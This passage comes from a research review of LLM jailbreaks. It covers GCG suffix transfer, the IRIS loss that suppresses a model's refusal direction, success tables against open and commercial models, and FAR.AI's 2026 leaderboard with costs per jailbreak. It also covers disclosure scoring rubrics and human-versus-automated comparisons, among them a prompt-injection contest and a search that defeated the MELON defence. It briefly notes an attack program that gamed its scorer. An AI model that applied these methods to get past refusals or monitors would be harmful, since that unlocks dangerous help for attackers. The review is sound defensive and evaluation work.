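Claude 2's low rate may partly reflect a filter, because Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen some requests before they reached the model. They still got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request, then using the suffix. But a person had to invent the game, so that attack took more skill than pasting in a suffix.

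### Why a suffix transfers

A suffix found on one model can work on another that has different weights and even splits the same text into different tokens. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of a set of three-token prompts, found by searching on GPT-2, also made a larger OpenAI model write toxic text.

They partly attribute the GPT-3.5 result to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough imitation of that model. In image research, attacks carry over much better between a model and its imitation than between models trained independently. They suggest testing this explanation by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on the originals improve.

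In one reported comparison, suffixes developed on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from the other source models. However, the result is an average over several target models, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from attacks on Claude, as the explanation would predict.

Imitation can't fully explain the transfer, since the suffixes also worked on models that Vicuna didn't imitate. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar text. They mention a theory from image research that classifiers rely partly on patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. Two models trained on similar data would learn some of the same patterns, and an attack on those patterns would work on both.

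During the first half of the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss on those models fell quickly and success on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on closed models began to decline, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. The early changes to the suffix probably exploited something the models had in common, and the later ones quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore miss the one that transfers best. Testing suffixes from intermediate steps on another open model that the search doesn't use could help to find it.

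Using more source models might also reduce overfitting. Adding Guanaco to Vicuna raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 percent but lowered it on GPT-4. Some of the gain could be due to a lucky random seed, because only one suffix came from the larger set of models and two from Vicuna alone.

### Are the suffixes really universal?

In 2024, researchers disagreed about how well GCG's suffixes transfer. Huang, Shah and colleagues, in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), cite a study by Meade and colleagues as evidence that the suffixes don't transfer to a broad range of models. In their own experiments, suffixes transferred better, even though they should have been less universal than Zou and colleagues'.

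They ran a separate search for each of 50 harmful requests, using one request and one model at a time. Then they tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models. In the table, the middle column gives the success rate when each suffix is used only on the request it was made for. The last column gives the rate for the single best suffix across all 50 requests:

| Target model | Each suffix on its own request | Best suffix on all requests |
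|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, searched directly | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3, searched directly | 2% | 18% |
| Vicuna-v1.5, by transfer | 50% | 94% |
| Mistral-v0.1, by transfer | 54% | 92% |
| Mistral-v0.2, by transfer | 22% | 82% |

One suffix can beat 50 tailored ones because GCG's results are far from the best possible and vary a lot. If GCG found the best possible suffix for every request, this would almost never happen on the model it had searched. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds, the number of requests that a suffix unlocked changed considerably. The request used in the search also mattered. Over ten runs, the five best requests produced significantly stronger suffixes than the five worst.

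Whether researchers report the average suffix or the best one can explain much of the apparent disagreement. Suppose 47 out of 50 suffixes each work on 5 percent of requests, and the other three each work on 80 percent. A researcher who reports the average gets 9.5 percent and concludes that the suffixes aren't universal. Another who reports the best gets 80 percent and concludes that universal suffixes are easy to make. Both are correct, because the average describes what an attacker can expect from one search, while the maximum describes what an attacker can get by running many searches and testing the results.

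Researchers don't always say whether a published transfer rate is the best result from several attacks or an average. Zou and colleagues, for example, describe the same chart of transfer to open models as the best of three suffixes in one place and as an average in another.

Picking the best of 50 also makes the chosen suffix look a little better than it is, since some of its success on those requests will be luck. Huang and colleagues checked this on GPT-4o with their improved attack, described below. The chosen suffix worked on 82 percent of the original requests and 76 percent of 50 new ones. With so few requests, the six-point difference could easily be chance, so the suffix really did work on a wide range of requests.

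The paper defines the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models. Finding it, however, means trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests, or 2,500 queries to the target. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who needs only one query per request, but that applies only once the suffix has been selected. A provider that closes suspicious accounts could interrupt the selection.

How much transfer a study finds also depends on which models it tests. GCG suffixes transferred well to Vicuna and the Mistral models but poorly to Llama-2 and Llama-3, even after selection.

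Success rates also depend on the test requests and the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues' improved attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection, against a version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers. On HarmBench, the rate for one suffix was only 25 percent. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success and sometimes relied on human judgment, while Huang and colleagues used a classifier, Llama Guard 2. In the rerun of GCG described earlier, Li and colleagues used a separate classifier as judge and found a much lower success rate for universal suffixes.

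The evidence suggests that a typical GCG suffix is far from universal, but an attacker who generates many of them can often find one that works on most requests to some models.

### Searching for suffixes that carry further

If some suffixes made for one request work on most others, they probably do something more general than make the model's reply open in one particular way. Huang and colleagues suspected that these suffixes switch off the model's refusal mechanism. They tested this by searching for suffixes with a new loss, IRIS, that directly rewards suppressing refusal.

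IRIS uses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues proposed. Its loss is

loss = −(1 − β) × log p(target answer | input) + β × the sum of (r · a)²

Here r is the refusal direction, and a is the model's activation at the last token of the input. The sum covers every layer. The dot product r · a measures how strongly the activation points towards refusal, and β sets the weight given to this measure.

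Take a toy model with one layer, in which r is (1, 0) and β is 0.75:

| Suffix | Target loss | Activation | (r · a)² | IRIS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (4, 2) | 16 | 12.5 |
| B | 3 | (1, 5) | 1 | 1.5 |

GCG would choose suffix A because it makes the target answer more likely. IRIS chooses suffix B, which comes much closer to removing the signal to refuse. That should help B work on other requests, and on other models if they represent refusal in a similar way.

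Huang and colleagues also replaced the standard target, "Sure, here is", with text the model produced after they edited its activations to suppress refusal. A model is more likely to produce an answer in its own words than a stock phrase. This change raised the success rate on Llama-3 by a little over six percentage points.

With both changes, the success rate for individual requests on Llama-3 rose from 2 to 50 percent. The Llama-3 suffixes, which target that model's refusal direction, also worked on 82 percent of requests with Vicuna and 90 percent with both Mistral models, but on only 8 percent with Llama-2.

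The researchers also added the new loss to AutoDAN, the evolutionary search that starts from a hand-written jailbreak. They developed all the attacks on Llama-3 and tested the best text from each on 50 new requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
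| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The first row fits Zou and colleagues' explanation of transfer fairly well. GCG suffixes from Llama-3 worked on GPT-3.5 for 20 percent of requests, compared with 47.4 percent for the best short suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco. The comparison is rough because the requests, judges and model versions differed. In the second row, a better loss raised the rate to 86 percent with the same source model, so the attacker doesn't need an imitation of ChatGPT.

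Suppressing refusal improved transfer for both algorithms and all four targets, making it the best-supported predictor of transfer in these experiments. Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes that dominated the model's attention tended to work on more requests. Their correlations don't establish that the same suffixes would work on more models.

### Prompts that carry by their meaning

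In the table's GPT-4o column above, GCG's strings worked on 2 percent of requests and AutoDAN's readable prompts worked on 56 percent, even though both attacks used the same source model. Part of this difference may come from the hand-written jailbreak that AutoDAN starts with, rather than from its search.

A role-play can carry over between models because its effect depends largely on what the words mean. Any capable model understands an instruction to play a character, regardless of its tokenizer or training. Some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, for example, worked almost every time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The effect of a GCG suffix depends more on how particular models react to particular tokens.

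But readable prompts don't always transfer better, because a model can understand a prompt without obeying it. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in Wei and colleagues' tests. In Zou and colleagues' results, plainly asking for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" never worked on Claude 1 or PaLM-2, while a suffix worked on more than a third of requests.

Some suffixes are also partly meaningful. One of Zou and colleagues' strings included a garbled request to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in it, which is close to the search's objective. They report, only as an anecdote, that searches with several requests and models were more likely to produce suffixes with some recognisable structure. This would make sense, because an instruction that many models follow is one way to lower the loss on all of them.

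Anyone can copy and reuse a hand-written prompt, which is how the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection spread, and a suffix is just as easy to copy. Most of the skill in both kinds of attack goes into finding the text. GCG requires a model's weights, suitable hardware and someone who can run the search, but anyone can paste in the resulting suffix without these.

When a copied attack stops working, a role-play is easier to repair than a suffix. A user can read the role-play, guess which part triggered the refusal and reword it. A suffix offers few such clues, and changing even a few characters often breaks it, so its user would probably have to wait for someone to run a search for a new one.

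Combining published jailbreak techniques can also produce new attacks. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, so a suffix that works on 47.4 percent of requests wouldn't count.

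| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The same techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two. How widely these attacks worked depended at least as much on the target model's safeguards as on the attack text. Other techniques or more searching might still find universal jailbreaks on the two models where these found none.

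Some of the successful attacks took little original work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they used material from public forums and code repositories, and a person could find such material in about 15 minutes with a search engine. For cybersecurity requests alone, the cost of developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 fell to $24.

FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model can try another. An attacker who only wants an answer may not need a jailbreak that transfers if one sufficiently capable model is easy to break.

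### How to score reach

A company that receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers grade reports themselves by opaque rules, and that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak at all. It calls on developers to publish their grading rubrics.

One published formula measures reach across models directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

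score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

0DIN scores an attack by the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which it works, and by the quality of the models' answers. In its example, an attack that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80 percent, scores 6.95 out of 10.

Attacks that differ greatly in reach can get similar scores. An attack that worked on only one model from one vendor, but on every subject and with perfect answers, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65. The attack in 0DIN's example scores almost the same, although it works on seven times as many models.

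The Frontier Model Forum's framework of late 2026 takes a different approach and leaves out the number of models. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

| Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models or tools | Gives about the same abilities as a model without safeguards |
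| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up and use it |

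Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The Forum adds the results into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. A jailbreak that anyone can use for many tasks therefore can't rate highly if it gives users no new capability.

Breadth here means different kinds of work. A jailbreak that gets a model both to find software vulnerabilities and to write malware could receive a 3 for scope, but one that only unlocks malware writing apparently could not, even if it works on every such request. FAR.AI's three-quarters rule counts the share of requests within a domain, so it would treat those two cases quite differently.

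Rating deployment separately from discovery is useful for automated attacks. Suppose somebody uses weeks of computing time to find a suffix that makes a model carry out cyberattack tasks. The suffix would be hard to discover but might be very easy to deploy. If the finder posted it on a public forum, its discovery rating would jump to 3, although the text and its effect on the model hadn't changed. A long hand-written conversation that only an expert can steer might remain hard to deploy even after publication.

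The system resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, after restoring access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It also uses four measures, which SecurityBrief UK lists as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the new version.

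Kumari reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 of its provisional framework on different jailbreaks and accept public comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

Ratings will also change as other models and tools improve, because capability gain depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that scores 3 for gain in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 even if the model it attacks hasn't changed. Similarly, if Grok 4.5 will do a task today after a $24 search, a jailbreak that gets a better-defended model to do the same task may give an attacker very little extra capability.

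## Do machines or people find jailbreaks better today?

Comparing how well people and programs find jailbreaks is harder than rating a single jailbreak, because studies use different definitions of success and rarely give both sides the same number of tries.

### What counts as a success

The simplest automatic test searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This tends to overstate how well attacks work. If the toy model answers a request for a pancake recipe by remarking that pancakes are a popular breakfast, the test counts a success even though the attacker has no recipe. The test can also miss a success, since a model may apologise and then give the recipe.

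Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that jailbreak developers exaggerate their success more often than not. They found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so a compliant answer may be useless. Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, uses requests for specific information and a judge model that decides whether each reply refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5. An irrelevant reply, such as a remark about breakfast, would count as compliance but get a very low rating for specificity. Even this method can overrate replies, because the version of the instructions printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells a judge who is unsure between two ratings to give the higher one.

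*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge whether each attack had succeeded. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question as the attacker wanted, contained something the question asked for, and did more than rephrase or translate the question. The last check matters for attacks that use ciphers or rare languages, because a model may only translate the request. Three people labelled 640 replies, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 94.84 percent.

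A program that searches for a high score may find a flaw in the scoring instead of a jailbreak. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking program had to make a model print a certain term. The program learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but revealed very little about the defence, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

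Some test requests also aren't forbidden in practice. In *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, nine models answered 42 percent of 160 "forbidden" questions without any attack. The rate was 3 percent for illegal activities but 86 percent for political activities. An attack that succeeds on a quarter of requests may therefore do worse than asking directly. On Llama-3.1, plain questions succeeded 39 percent of the time, while the 17 attacks averaged 26 percent, apparently because the model had learned to refuse the jailbreak text itself.

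### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and programs in 2025. They held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the results with those of their evolutionary search.

The contest tested prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Competitors wrote text that the organisers inserted into the data an AI agent was reading, and tried to make the agent do a task its user hadn't requested. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

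The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. On each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This is the result most favourable to people, but it compares the combined efforts of a crowd with a single run of one algorithm.

A crowd can reliably find a jailbreak even if most of its members fail. If 100 people each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99 percent.

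An algorithm would benefit from repeated runs in the same way, as Nasr and colleagues expected. If every run had a 69 percent chance of success on each scenario, the success rate would rise to 90 percent with two independent runs and 99 percent with four. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the search might keep failing on the harder scenarios.

Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since people chose how much effort to spend on each scenario.

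It is also hard to say which side was more efficient. Nasr and colleagues report that the crowd needed fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50. However, the query limit seems to apply to each person separately, so 100 people with 50 queries each could send 5,000 in total. Using fewer queries also doesn't necessarily take less time, because a person may spend several minutes writing one, while a program can send hundreds in that time.

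The share of submissions that succeeded is also a poor measure of human skill, because it mixes experts with beginners and with people who sent the same text repeatedly. The prizes distorted it too. Shorter attacks scored more points, so competitors who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. This may help explain why 28.8 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, but 43.7 percent succeeded with one.

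### Old prompts against automated attacks

Earlier studies often compared one automated attack with another. In the 2024 HarmBench results, GCG did better than PAIR and TAP on Llama-2-13B but much worse on R2D2, so the ranking depended on the model. Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo both by hand and with GPT-4 writing the questions, but the tasks, models and numbers of tries differed, so the results don't show which was better.

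Chu and colleagues tested hand-written prompts and automated attacks on the same questions, and the table gives some of the success rates. The first results column covers all the models each attack could run on. AutoDAN and GCG could run on only five, all of them open. The last column gives the average with eight defences working together.

| Attack | Average | Llama-3.1 | With eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
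| None | 42% | 39% | not reported |
| AIM, a hand-written role-play | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written template and random search | 87% | 55% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 48% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 41% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 43% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 32% | 36% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack uses a template with random search, and its high average supports combining human and automated work. DrAttack is a program that splits a request into parts and replaces some words to make the request look less suspicious.

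Wei and colleagues had already tested the AIM prompt in 2023. It still worked every time on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study, but never on Llama-3 or Llama-3.1. The other two hand-written prompts succeeded 43 percent of the time on average, barely more often than asking without an attack.

These results don't show that people are worse at finding jailbreaks, because nobody revised the hand-written prompts when they failed. Chu and colleagues took the three most popular prompts from a sharing website and used them unchanged. Most of the automated attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times for each question, and GCG had 500 steps. A person with 50 tries might have done much better than AIM.

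In the last column, the success rates of AutoDAN and random search with a template both fell to zero, probably because their prompts still resembled the hand-written ones they began with. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack, which don't need a known jailbreak to start from, still succeeded some of the time. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers give lower priority to attacks built on old prompts.

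But filters that stop an attack in this test might not stop one adapted to them. One of the eight defences, Meta's Prompt Guard, alone cut the template attack's success rate from 87 percent to zero. Nasr and colleagues' search later got past a newer version of that filter 94 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their test used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

### FAR.AI's test of July 2026

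FAR.AI's leaderboard offers better evidence about what human skill adds, because a person and a random process worked with the same parts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain that they adapted most of their 67 techniques instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

Twenty-three of the techniques can be used on their own to make a request. The others add something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question. For the toy model, an attacker might hide the pancake request in a half-finished cookbook, ask the model to act as a chef and then ask for more detail. The techniques allow over 100 million valid combinations.

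A program drew the 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced tester chose the 500 expert-guided ones. Both sets covered the 23 main techniques about equally. Timm and colleagues call the first method random search, but it draws each combination independently, while Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search builds on its successes.

The researchers tried every combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. A combination that worked on at least four of the eight moved on to 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called it universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75 percent.

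A combination that passed in several domains still counted only once for that model, so dividing the number of universal jailbreaks by the number of combinations gives the yield:

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Random yield | Expert, out of 500 | Expert yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
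| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The expert's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. An attacker would need to try about 56 random combinations to find one that worked on Gemini, but only two or three of the expert's. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in several domains.

The models answered few of the requests without a jailbreak, so easy requests don't explain these results. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

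The expert mainly contributed good judgment about which techniques to use. The expert's favourite techniques raised success rates when they appeared in random combinations, while some that the expert left out had no effect or lowered them. The same models and domains were weak against both random and expert combinations. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on existing weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. One person chose all 500 combinations, so the gain might be quite different with another expert.

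### What the costs mean

The costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages. The researchers spent about $3,650 on random combinations for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, and divided each total by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found on Grok may be close variants of one another.

Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests combinations one by one and stops at the first reliable success. In simplified form, the estimate is

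cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried

The attacker first tries a combination on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly confident that it is universal. The estimate also goes up if the successful combinations are very similar, because an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

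By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where random combinations succeeded, and one for Gemini costs $307 to $581. For cybersecurity requests on Grok, the cost is $206, much higher than the $24 average in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Testing every combination fully, without first screening them on eight requests, would raise Grok's costs to $719 to $954.

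All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's techniques and software, and they don't include the expert's time. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

### Why finding nothing doesn't prove safety

The figure of over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a statistical limit. Suppose 0.3 percent of all random combinations worked on Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws would miss every one is

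0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

If none of 1,000 combinations works, the researchers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in a thousand do, but they can't conclude that none do. If one in a million worked, the 100 million combinations would still include 100 universal jailbreaks, and a test of 1,000 would almost certainly miss them all.

The estimate is the same wherever random combinations found nothing, including for biological requests on Grok and Gemini. So it mostly reflects the size of the test, and doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure.

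The judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's team labelled 600 replies, and the three automated checks missed 23.6 percent of those the team classed as successful and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. If these error rates were the same for all requests, a combination would have to work on about 98 percent of a domain's requests to reach a measured 75 percent. The rates probably vary, but the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

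In another respect, the judging was lenient, because the researchers checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were accurate. They respond to Souly and colleagues' worry about useless replies by citing recent work, which finds that the loss of ability disappears as models become more capable. That is not certain, since Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at difficult science questions.

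The most important limit of the test by Timm and colleagues is that it excluded every attack that improves by repeatedly querying or inspecting the target, because running such searches on so many requests would have cost too much. The excluded attacks include GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a 2026 method from Davies and others. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. The test therefore can't show how well automated search works on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

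People have also had more success than this test might suggest. Davies reported in 2025 that his team had broken every leading model it tested. In June 2026, the Amazon researchers' plain request got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic added a new classifier before FAR.AI tested the model.

In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which gives some support to FAR.AI's earlier ranking. This agreement is about how strong the models' defences are, not whether people or programs are better at breaking them.

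### Do people supply the ideas and machines the volume?

Much of the evidence suggests that people think of new attacks and machines try them in large numbers. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attempts their search made and found encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, but no strategy that seemed completely new. FAR.AI's random combinations used techniques that people had already developed, and the most successful attack in Chu and colleagues' study began with a template that people had refined by hand.

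But programs can sometimes find useful attacks without being told what will work. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent twice with different instructions and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Given a description of MELON, the search quickly found conditional instructions that made the agent behave differently in the two runs. Such instructions were not new, but nobody had to point out that they would work here. GCG's unreadable suffixes are also unlike anything a person would normally write, although people invented the algorithm that finds them.

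People can also make many attempts. The contest's perfect score depended on hundreds of participants, and the best individual did only slightly better than the search. The FAR.AI expert succeeded by choosing well among known techniques, which Zymet and colleagues' bandit also learned to do. The bandit needed 10,000 rounds of feedback, whereas the expert relied on experience and didn't tailor combinations of techniques to any particular model.
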